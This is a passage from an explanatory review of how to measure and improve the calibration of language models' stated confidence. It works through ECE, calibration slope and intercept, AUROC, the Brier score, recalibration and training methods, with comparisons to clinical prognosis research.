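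Stated confidence itself never changed in this experiment, so the result is not evidence that it is unstable. But it means that "stated confidence beats token probabilities" is an incomplete claim without the prompts. Kim and Kang's checklist asks researchers to report:

- the full prompt and settings that produced the answer, and the text in front of it when they read the token probabilities;
- which answer they scored, and the source and exact wording of any answer they supplied;
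- how they combined the token probabilities and decided whether an answer was correct;
- a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE, with the method for computing ECE;
- the uncertainty in the difference between the two signals.

### Screening before scoring

A calibration score is hard to interpret if the model gives nearly the same confidence figure every time. *Screen Before You Interpret*, also by Cacioli, describes a check to run first, adapted from clinical assessment. The current version is from November 2026.

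1. Remove refusals and any values that software filled in, and report how many there were.
2. Choose a cut point, such as 90%, and count confidence at or above it as high.
3. Call the signal invalid if confidence is high on at least 95% of the errors, or low on at least half of the correct answers, with enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation.
4. Call it valid only if low confidence is measurably more common on errors than on correct answers. If the reverse is clearly true, it is invalid. If neither is clear, it is indeterminate.

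The researcher computes calibration and ranking only after applying the validity screen. The screen's result depends heavily on the cut point. A model that gives 95% to every correct answer and 85% to every wrong one separates them perfectly, but it fails at a cut point of 50 because all its figures count as high. Cacioli applied the screen to 33 models, including frontier ones, on multiple-choice exam questions. Of these, 24 were invalid at a cut point of 50, but 28 or 29 were valid at cut points of 90 to 95. The study of seven small models used a cut point of 50 and an older version of the screen, so its conclusion that all seven were invalid is less secure than the finding that they mostly gave figures of 95 or more.

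The screen also needs at least 35 errors from a model to establish that the model is confident on nearly all of them, and up to 139 if the share of confident errors is close to 95%. In a separate test, 20 frontier models answered 452 two-choice questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Ten of the models made fewer than 35 errors. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models received the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

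Cacioli has corrected serious mistakes in the first version of the paper. Its most striking claim, that DeepSeek-R1 was more confident when it was wrong, came from misrecorded refusals. The model had declined to answer 71 of 72 questions in one part of the test, but the software recorded these refusals as confident answers and the grader marked them wrong. Without that part, DeepSeek-R1 made six errors, too few to show whether its confidence tracked correctness, though it withdrew 95% of its correct answers. In another dataset, the software had entered a confidence of 50 for 980 of one model's 1,500 replies because it couldn't find a figure.

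Cacioli also withdrew an analysis of other researchers' data that nobody could reproduce from the released files. The evidence that the screen predicted how useful a model's confidence would be was nearly circular, because the screen's results and the measure of usefulness came from the same responses. A model that kept 80% of its answers at random passed an earlier version of the screen about half the time, so Cacioli added the requirement in step 4. Cacioli made these changes after seeing the data, and nobody has yet tested the revised keep-or-withdraw screen on new models.

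### One judgement in three formats

Studies of language models' stated confidence would benefit from asking for the same judgement in several formats and reporting each separately, as the PiPS2 researchers did for prognosis. When a doctor answers several questions about one patient, the questions should always come in the same order, because a doctor who has just written "months" may hesitate to give a 30% chance of surviving two months. Researchers should also count missing estimates. In Sydney, half of the eligible patients had none.

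A protocol for language models could look like this. It is a proposal that combines these habits with formats from the AI literature.

| Step | What the model sees | What it must give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | An answer |
| 2 | The question and its answer | The probability that the answer is correct, from 0 to 100 |
| 3 | The question and its answer | One of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea" |
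| 4 | The question and its answer | "Submit" or "pass": a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and a pass scores 0 |

Steps 2 to 4 each take place in a new conversation, so that one reply can't influence the next. This isn't possible with a doctor, who remembers earlier answers. If a researcher keeps all the steps in one conversation, their order should be fixed.

Suppose the model answers that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, states a 90% probability of being correct, chooses "fairly confident" and then passes. At 90%, submitting the answer would score 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points on average, so the pass is inconsistent with the stated percentage. Under these rules, submitting has a positive expected score whenever the probability is above two-thirds.

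*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports such contradictions in five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers measured confidence with a percentage, five labels, and a choice to answer or pass with these same points. The rank correlation was 0.13 between percentages and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between percentages and choices. The percentages varied little, with 87% of them at 90 or higher, which would weaken their correlations with the other measures. But this can't explain why the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had given at least 90%.

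The same study shows why researchers shouldn't pool formats. The low calibration error it reports for stated confidence applies only to the labels, after the researchers converted them to numbers and recalibrated them, and not to the percentages. A combined "stated confidence" score would hide that difference.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, under scoring rules that favored answering only when the probability of being correct was above a stated threshold. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect on the rate. Researchers who use step 4, which lets the model pass, should therefore keep its wording fixed and vary the penalty for wrong answers, to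 check that the model passes more often as the penalty rises.

Refusals need their own category. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each one as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. But many of the refusals were from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text, which doesn't indicate how confident they were. Cacioli's errors show the danger of treating a value supplied by software as the model's own. Reporting the number of refusals, and the score with and without them, avoids both problems.

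### Whether there is a stable confidence to measure

If a model states 95% confidence in an answer and then passes on the question, a critic may conclude that it has no stable confidence and that the number is just a product of the prompt. *Not One Belief* (2026) offers some support for this view. It compares stated confidence with the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. During conversations, this probability changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer, whereas stated confidence changed mostly with the length of the conversation, and mainly in one small model.

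A model's stated confidence can be calibrated even if the model has no stable internal level of confidence. If answers marked 90% under a certain prompt are right 90% of the time, that figure is calibrated for that prompt, whatever process produced it. Cacioli therefore treats validity as a property of the combination of model, question format and task.

How well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones can be quite stable when the format stays fixed. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, 20 models gave their confidence as percentages on two samples of exam questions, and their AUROCs on the two samples had a correlation of 0.88. But these AUROCs had almost no correlation with how well the models' keep-or-withdraw choices tracked correctness (a rank correlation of −0.07). The tasks also differed, so the change in format may not fully explain this result.

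This reply answers only part of the objection. The PiPS2 clinicians' categories and probabilities could have come from the same beliefs, but no single probability justifies both stating 95% confidence and passing on the question. The model may have failed to apply the scoring rule, since models hardly responded to the stated threshold even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct. The contradictions could therefore come from poor rule-following, unstable confidence or both, and the experiments on small open models can't separate them. The experiments also give little reason to assume that frontier models behave the same way.

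Researchers comparing models should use the same questions, scale and timing, treat refusals the same way, and repeat the comparison with at least one other reasonable prompt. If the order of the models changes, they should report both results instead of naming a winner. The same caution applies to public rankings. Scale Labs publishes calibration errors for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, based on each model's stated confidence. Those errors were measured under that benchmark's procedure, so a company that plans to show users a confidence figure would need to test the model again with its own prompt.

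## Calibration: do the stated percentages come true?

After choosing a prompt and collecting a model's stated confidence, researchers can compare the percentages with the share of answers that are right. AI researchers usually reduce this comparison to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). Medical statisticians prefer a graph and a few separate measures, because a single number can hide errors that need different corrections.

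### Expected calibration error

To calculate ECE, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on). Within each bin, the researcher finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy and ignores its sign. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − average confidenceₖ|

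Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total number of answers.

Consider two imaginary models that each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| B | 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| B | 75% | 400 | 160 | 40% |

Model A has an ECE of 0. For Model B, the gap is 5 points on 600 questions and 35 points on the other 400, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.17. Model A gets its perfect score by stating its overall accuracy every time, like the constant forecaster that Xia and colleagues simulated.

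ECE also depends on the bins. Suppose a model states 81% on 100 questions and gets 91 right, then states 89% on another 100 and gets 79 right. With ten equal bins, all 200 answers fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups separate and the ECE is 0.10. The choice matters for real models too. ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculated ECE with ten bins and also a smoothed version without bin edges. With bins, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.069 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.086, a difference of 0.017. With smoothing, they scored 0.059 and 0.115, a difference of 0.056.

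Small samples make ECE too high. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of right answers in each bin will differ from the stated confidence by chance, and because ECE ignores the sign of these differences, they add up instead of cancelling. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model answered 100 questions, ten each at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, its ECE would average about 0.10. With 1,000 questions spread the same way, it would average about 0.03. Researchers therefore can't fairly compare an ECE from a small test with one from a large test.

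Because ECE ignores signs, it also doesn't show the direction of the error. Two models that are right 80% of the time have the same ECE if one always states 90% and the other always states 70%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. For Model B it is 87% − 70% = 17 points. Because this measure compares averages, errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

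### Four levels of calibration

"Calibrated" can mean several things. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four levels of calibration for statistical models that predict a patient's risk. A model that meets one level also meets the levels before it. The table's last column applies the levels to language models.

| Level | Requirement for a medical risk model | Equivalent for a language model |
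|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the share of patients who have the event | Average confidence equals overall accuracy |
| Weak | In addition, the risks are neither too spread out nor too bunched | The same, for stated confidence |
| Moderate | Among patients with the same predicted risk, that share have the event | Of the answers marked 80%, 80% are right, and likewise for every other figure |
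| Strong | This holds for every combination of patient characteristics | The figure matches the model's success rate on every individual question |

Forecasts can easily achieve mean calibration without being informative. PiPS2 tested mean calibration by comparing doctors' average probabilities with actual survival.

Weak calibration is stricter but can still miss errors. Suppose a model states 50%, 75% and 90% confidence on 100 questions each and gets 55, 65 and 95 right. Its average confidence matches its overall accuracy, and the usual test of spread detects no problem. Yet the stated figures are off by 5, 10 and 5 points, so the model is weakly but not moderately calibrated.

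Most people use "calibration" to mean moderate calibration, and the word has that meaning in the earlier sections. Van Calster and colleagues recommend moderate calibration as the goal for medical models, partly because they prove that it is enough to prevent harmful decisions, as they define them.

They consider strong calibration unrealistic. When a model uses many characteristics, or continuous ones such as age, almost every patient is unique, so nobody can observe how often the event happens in identical patients. For a language model, repeated sampling gives a success rate for each question, but strong calibration would still be a demanding standard. Most of the success rates that Wang and colleagues measured were exactly 0 or 1. On all of those questions, a strongly calibrated model would have to state about 0% when its answer was wrong and about 100% when it was right. Between the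 moderate and strong levels, researchers can check calibration within subgroups, such as questions on one subject.

### Intercept and slope

Medical statisticians test for weak calibration by fitting an equation to the predictions and outcomes. For a language model, it is:

logit P(correct) = a + b × logit(stated confidence)

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, 1.10 at 75% and 2.94 at 95%, and it is negative below 50%. The equation describes how the chance of being correct changes with the stated figure. If a = 0 and b = 1, the chance of being correct equals the stated figure, and no correction of this kind is needed.

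The number b is the calibration slope. If b is below 1, the stated figures are too spread out, so the high ones tend to be too high and the low ones too low. This is common in medical models fitted too closely to a small set of patients. If b is above 1, the figures are too close together.

For Model B, the equation must map 95% to 90% and 75% to 40%. The logits of the stated figures are 2.94 and 1.10, and those of the actual shares are 2.20 and −0.41. The slope is (2.20 + 0.41) / (2.94 − 1.10), or about 1.41 when calculated from the unrounded logits, and the intercept is about −1.95.

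So Model B is overconfident on average, but its stated percentages are too close together. Its confidence differs by only 20 percentage points between its better and worse answers, while their accuracy differs by 50 points. Neither fact is visible from its ECE of 0.17. Some statisticians call predictions that are too spread out "too confident" and predictions that are too bunched "too modest", so they would call Model B too modest even though it is overconfident in the sense used here.

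The meaning of the intercept a depends on whether b is also fitted. When b is free to vary, a is the logit of the model's accuracy at a stated confidence of 50%. Model B's intercept of −1.95 implies that it would be right about 12% of the time when it stated 50%, but this is extrapolation, because it never stated 50%. To measure average overconfidence, statisticians fix b at 1 and fit only a. The documentation for CalibrationCurves, software for these calculations, uses "calibration intercept" only for this second version. It is about −1.20 for Model B, which means that the odds of a right answer are on average about 0.3 times the stated odds. For Model A it is 0. Model A has no slope, because a slope can't be estimated when the stated confidence never varies.

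The intercept and slope are both unreliable in small samples. In a simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, the same risk model had a slope of 1.00 when they tested it on 10,000 patients and 0.75 when they tested it on 100. To estimate the two numbers, they recommend at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it. For a language model, that would mean at least 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time would need about 2,000 questions to produce 100 wrong answers.

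The equation does not work for statements of 0% or 100%, because their logits are infinite. This is a minor problem for most medical models but a serious one for language models, because some, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, often state 100%. Leaving these answers out would hide the worst error a model can make, which is a wrong answer marked 100%. A researcher can replace 100% with 99.5%, for example, and 0% with 0.5%, but the choice of replacement affects the result. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the answers it marks 100% and 70% of an equal number it marks 80%. Replacing 100% with 99% gives a slope of 0.42, while replacing it with 99.9% gives 0.24. It is safer to try more than one replacement and to report separately how many answers the model marked 0% or 100% and how many of those were right.

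### Calibration curves

A calibration curve shows moderate calibration directly. The horizontal axis is stated confidence and the vertical axis is the share of answers that are right. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and a model is overconfident wherever its curve is below it.

Many published graphs plot one point for each bin, so they depend on the bins, as ECE does. A smooth curve avoids this by estimating accuracy at each level of confidence from answers with similar confidence, often weighting the closest ones most. A confidence band around the curve shows how uncertain the estimate is, and is usually widest where there are few cases. In an example in the CalibrationCurves documentation, the estimated actual risk is 5% for patients with a predicted risk of about 0.6%, but the band runs from 0% to 18%. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 200 patients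 with the event and 200 without it before drawing a smooth curve.

A further difficulty is that language models repeat the same few figures. If a model mostly states 80%, 95% and 100%, a smooth curve between 80% and 95% is largely guesswork. It would be better to plot a point for each common figure, with its margin of error and the number of answers. Model B's graph would have just two points. When it states 95%, 90% of its answers are right, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. When it states 75%, 40% are right, with a margin of about 5 percentage points. Both results are clearly below the diagonal, the second much further than the first.

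Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain why they prefer graphs to summary numbers. They wrote this guidance for STRATOS, an initiative that advises medical researchers on statistical methods, and *The Lancet Digital Health* published it as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They point out that one model can overestimate some risks and underestimate others, which is easy to see on a graph but not in a summary. They recommend reporting four things:

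- AUROC, to measure ranking;
- a smooth calibration curve;
- a measure of whether the predictions lead to better decisions, such as net benefit;
- a graph of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for people with and without the event.

For language models, the last of these would show stated confidence separately for right and wrong answers, which would make it obvious if a model stated 95% on nearly everything.

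The STRATOS group advises against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older method that sorts predictions into groups and tests whether the differences between predicted and observed frequencies could be due to chance. The test may miss serious miscalibration in a small study and flag trivial miscalibration in a very large one. It also doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

The group warns against 15 of the 32 measures it reviews, including accuracy at a fixed threshold and the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error. Most of the 15 can improve when the probabilities get worse. ECE is not one of them. The group objects that ECE depends on how researchers bin the predictions and that no summary can replace the curve. These objections are a reason to publish the curve alongside ECE, not to abandon ECE.

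### Correcting the figures

If a model's errors are consistent, a researcher can correct its stated percentages without changing the model. The simplest correction fixes the slope at 1 and shifts the intercept, which corrects the average but not the spread. Fitting the slope as well corrects both. Medical statisticians call this logistic recalibration, and the STRATOS group notes that it is similar to Platt scaling, a standard method in machine learning.

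Temperature scaling is another machine-learning method. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies it to stated confidence by dividing the logit of each figure by a number T, the temperature, and choosing the T that gives the lowest ECE. This is the equation above with a = 0 and b = 1/T. A temperature above 1 moves every figure towards 50%, and one below 1 moves it away.

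These corrections have very different effects on Model B. The actual shares of right answers are 90% and 40%.

| Correction | "95%" becomes | "75%" becomes | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 75% | 0.17 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 1.34 | 90% | 69% | 0.12 |
| Shifted intercept | 85% | 47% | 0.06 |
| Intercept and slope | 90% | 40% | 0 |

Temperature scaling does worst because it has no intercept. No temperature can move 75% below 50%, although the right figure is 40%. The best temperature is above 1, which brings the logits closer together, but the slope of 1.41 means they should be further apart. Temperature scaling works better when a model's only fault is that its figures are too far from 50%.

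The last row is perfect only because an equation with two adjustable numbers can always fit two groups. More generally, logistic recalibration always produces an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on the data used to fit it. Researchers should therefore fit a correction on one set of questions and test it on another.

None of these methods changes the order of the stated percentages, as long as the fitted slope is positive. In the study of small language models, it was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task. So recalibration can't make the percentages better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it can't improve Model A's percentages in any way.

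### Why a correction may not transfer

A correction is specific to the questions, prompt and model version that produced the data. Suppose a company corrects Model B so that "75%" becomes "40%", then uses the model on easier questions, where answers originally marked 75% are right 70% of the time. The correction replaces a figure that is 5 points too high with one that is 30 points too low.

Medical models have the same problem. The STRATOS group discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012. When researchers tested it on 894 women from 2015 to 2019, it ranked the patients well (AUROC 0.91), and its calibration slope of 0.93 was close to the ideal value of 1. But there were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted. Raising all the predictions fixes this for those women, but would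 make them too high in a hospital where ADNEX was already accurate. The group warns that patients, measurements and treatments can differ between places and periods.

Further training is a more thorough remedy than adjusting the stated percentages afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that calibration will transfer either. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence followed their true accuracy. In other subjects, it followed the consistency of their answers instead, so a model that almost always chose the same wrong option would tend to be confident in it. The models learned to track consistency before they learned to track accuracy, and only the earlier skill carried over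 to new sets of questions.

When a company trains a model on one set of questions and reports its calibration on similar ones, the model may therefore look well calibrated in the test and still be confidently wrong elsewhere. Yax and colleagues studied open models and multiple-choice questions, so the effect may be smaller or larger in frontier models.

### Figures for frontier models

Recent calibration figures for frontier models vary widely with the questions. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), 19 language models labelled texts and stated their confidence. The median ECE across tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 models all had medians above 0.157. The 95% interval for Opus 5 runs from 0.046 to 0.137, so the order of the three Claude models is uncertain. Errors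 on a few tasks could also be much larger than the median.

ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, covers slightly older models. GPT-5 at its standard reasoning setting had an ECE of 0.067, Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.344. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.053. With only 200 questions, chance may account for a good part of the lowest scores. The signed gap shows that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, which the ECE doesn't show.

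Calibration errors are much larger on Humanity's Last Exam. In late November 2026, the most accurate model on the Scale Labs leaderboard answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39 points. The next two models had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points, so accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration, even on the same questions.

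Scale Labs reports these errors as root-mean-square errors, not ECEs. This measure squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Model B would score 0.22 on it, compared with an ECE of 0.17. Neither measure shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, or how often answers marked "90%" are right.

The choice of measure can't explain the whole difference between the benchmarks. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces the leaderboard's February 2026 results, lists a root-mean-square error of 46 points for Claude Opus 4.6. If both measures use the same bins, the model's ECE must be at least 0.21 (the square of 0.46), three times its ECE on ConfidenceBench.

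Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question for human review only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance if it was multiple choice. This selection favours questions on which models give plausible but wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key may also add to the apparent overconfidence, because a correct answer given with 95% confidence counts as a confident error if the key is wrong. The same article describes a 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the listed answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

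## Discrimination and overall scores

A model's percentages can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a user decide which answers to trust. In the example from the previous section, Model A states 70% on all 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, so its ECE is 0. Model B also gets 700 right, but it states 95% on 600 answers, of which 540 are right, and 75% on the other 400, of which 160 are right. Its ECE is 0.17. A user with time to check 400 of Model B's answers can check those marked 75% and find 240 of the 300 errors. Model A's answers are all marked 70%, so the user would have to pick 400 at random and would find about 120 errors.

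### AUROC

To calculate AUROC, a researcher compares every right answer with every wrong one. A pair scores 1 if the right answer's confidence is higher, ½ if it is tied and 0 if it is lower. AUROC is the average score. The c-statistic in medicine is the same calculation, using pairs of patients in which one survived and the other died.

Model B has 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, which make 210,000 pairs.

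| Right answer | Wrong answer | Number of pairs | Score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 540 × 240 = 129,600 | 1 |
| 95% | 95% | 540 × 60 = 32,400 | ½ |
| 75% | 75% | 160 × 240 = 38,400 | ½ |
| 75% | 95% | 160 × 60 = 9,600 | 0 |

The scores add up to 165,000, so the AUROC is 165,000 / 210,000, or about 0.79. For Model A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

A third of Model B's pairs are ties, so the rule for ties matters. If ties scored 0, its AUROC would be 0.62, and if they scored 1, it would be 0.95. Ties also pull AUROC towards 0.5 when a model gives the same figure almost every time, as many language models do. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It states 95% on 950 answers and 20% on the other 50, all of which are wrong. Its AUROC is only 0.625, because 150 of its 200 errors are among the answers marked 95%. A table of how often the model states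 each figure, and how often those answers are right, would show that 20% is still a reliable warning.

### The Brier score

The Brier score takes account of both calibration and ranking:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, and zᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer stated with 95% confidence contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 if it is right and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is wrong.

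| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| Model B | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.2005 |
| Model B after recalibration | 0 | 0.79 | 0.150 |

Even before recalibration, Model B has a slightly better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated Model A. Recalibrating Model B changes its "95%" to 90% and its "75%" to 40%, which makes the difference much larger. Its AUROC does not change, because the answers stay in the same order.

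Adjusting the confidence values cannot separate Model A's correct answers from its incorrect ones, because all its answers have the same confidence. Separating them takes more information about the questions or answers. Miscalibration is therefore often easier to fix than poor ranking. A researcher can correct miscalibration with a few hundred graded answers and an equation with two adjustable numbers, although the correction may fail on new questions.

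The further information can be as simple as the question's subject. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, and gets 80 of the history questions and 50 of the chemistry questions right. Its AUROC is 0.5. If a researcher corrects the confidence for each subject separately, so that history answers stay at 80% and chemistry answers drop to 50%, the AUROC rises to 0.66 because the confidence now reflects the subject.

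Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, found a similar problem with clinical data. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the records of 300 hospital patients and asked it to predict which ones had acute kidney injury. Without worked examples in the prompt, 49% of the predictions were right and the average stated confidence was 86%. The confidence was no better than chance at predicting which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.50. Adding four examples raised accuracy to 68% and average confidence to 94%, but the AUROC was only 0.53.

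Dasula and colleagues then trained two replacements for the stated confidence. Both used a conventional statistical model's prediction for the same patient, and how much that model and the language model disagreed about which of the patient's measurements mattered. The simpler replacement had an ECE of 0.043 and an AUROC of 0.55, and the more flexible one had an ECE of 0.080 and an AUROC of 0.71. A researcher who looked only at ECE would choose the simpler one, which is barely better than the original confidence at identifying wrong predictions. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used one small model and 300 patients.

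### How well doctors and prognostic tools rank patients

Doctors can also differ mainly in how well they rank patients by risk. Winkler and Poses (1993), in *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, compared survival estimates from four types of physician for patients admitted to intensive care. All four groups were reasonably well calibrated. The physicians with the most experience and expertise did better overall, mainly because their probabilities discriminated better, so a study of calibration alone would have missed most of the difference. Averaging the estimates of two, three or four physicians for the same patient improved both calibration and discrimination on average.

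The PiPS2 researchers compared clinicians with several prognostic tools, which combine information such as symptoms, blood tests and the patient's ability to carry out daily activities. *Prognostic tools or clinical predictions* (Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues, 2021) reports c-statistics from 0.655 to 0.771 for four established tools, with the highest for the Palliative Prognostic (PaP) score. It doesn't give a c-statistic for the clinicians, but readers can calculate one from its counts. The researchers sorted the same 1,592 patients into three groups by their estimated chance of surviving 30 days, once using PaP and once using the clinicians' probabilities.

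| Estimated chance of survival | Patients (PaP) | Survived | Patients (clinicians) | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 794 | 687 | 790 | 674 |
| 30% to 70% | 655 | 306 | 593 | 292 |
| Below 30% | 143 | 22 | 209 | 49 |

Comparing every survivor with every non-survivor gives 0.771 for PaP, which matches the published figure, and 0.759 for the clinicians. The clinicians' exact percentages would probably score slightly higher, because sorting patients into only three groups creates many ties. PaP is not independent of clinical judgment, because it gives heavy weight to a clinician's survival estimate.

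The same method works for the clinicians' agreed predictions of "days", "weeks" and "months" in PiPS2, which looked overoptimistic when researchers counted errors in each direction. These predictions have a c-statistic of about 0.83 for surviving two weeks and 0.77 for surviving eight weeks. *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)* (Stone, Kalpakidou and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.825 and 0.837 at two weeks, and 0.776 and 0.810 at eight weeks, for statistical models designed for such patients. The higher figure in each pair is for a model that needs a blood test, which not all patients had. The clinicians therefore ranked patients nearly as well as the models did.

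Clinicians did worse in another study. Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison by Hui, Park and colleagues in which the c-statistic was 0.56 for clinicians and 0.64 for PaP. The clinicians' 95% interval was 0.46 to 0.66, so they may have done no better than chance.

### Training a model on the Brier score

Since the Brier score rewards both calibration and ranking, training a model to improve it might be expected to improve both. Wang and colleagues studied this using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One method, called RLCR, gives each response this reward:

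Reward = z − (c − z)²

A right answer (z = 1) given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer (z = 0) scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics questions using RLCR and two related methods. During training, ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The model trained with RLCR also lowered its confidence too little on harder questions. Its accuracy was 90.8% on the MATH-500 mathematics questions and 51.8% on the harder MinervaMath set, a drop of 39.1 percentage points, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7 points.

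The final test results were better than the training results, with an average AUROC across eight mathematics benchmarks of 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model. The training results may have been worse because these methods discarded questions during training if the model's eight responses were all right or all wrong, and such questions may be the easiest to rank. The evidence therefore indicates that a Brier-based reward doesn't reliably improve ranking, though it doesn't always make ranking worse.

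Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's habits before training. They tested three open models, and each stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of its responses. Reinforcement learning can reward a low figure only when the model tries one. In their simplified mathematical version, the strength of the push towards or away from each confidence figure is:

Push on figure i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

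Here πᵢ is the probability that the model states figure i, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it, and J is the average reward over all figures. If the model states 30% only once in 1,000 responses, the push towards 30% is multiplied by 0.001, even if 30% would be ideal. With eight responses per question, a figure with a 1% probability would appear at least once for only about 8% of questions. The model can still lower its ECE by moving from one common high figure to another, such as from 95% to 85%, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

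Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each of the model's 50 responses to a question a confidence target halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 35 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 85% for each right response and 35% for each wrong one. Most raw targets were at the extremes, so the researchers selected the same number of examples for each target. The model learned confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it wouldn't copy mistakes.

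Starting from CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. For RLCR, it lowered ECE on the mathematics benchmarks from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On general reasoning questions, which differed from the training questions, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18 but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. Compared with the original model, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered ECE on the general questions from 0.47 to 0.25 but made ranking worse, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61.

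One result shows how a low ECE can mislead. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, a model trained with a method called DCPO was right 83% of the time and had an ECE of only 0.023. Its AUROC was 0.59, because nearly all of its confidence figures were close to its overall accuracy. Starting from CalibSFT raised the AUROC to 0.76, but also raised the ECE to 0.136 and the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.165. The second model's confidence figures are worse as they stand, but contain more information that a later correction could use.

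### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score alone can't show whether a model needs better calibration or better ranking. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, reviews several ways to divide it into parts. The best known comes from Allan Murphy, who worked on weather forecasts. It puts answers with the same stated confidence into groups:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

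- Reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ)²
- Resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accuracyₖ − p)²
- Uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, N is the total number of answers, and p is the model's overall accuracy. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when accuracy differs more between the groups. Uncertainty depends only on p.

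For Model B, reliability is 0.0505, resolution is 0.060 and uncertainty is 0.210, which gives its Brier score of 0.2005. Recalibration reduces reliability to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the score falls to 0.150. For Model A, reliability and resolution are both 0, so the score equals the uncertainty.

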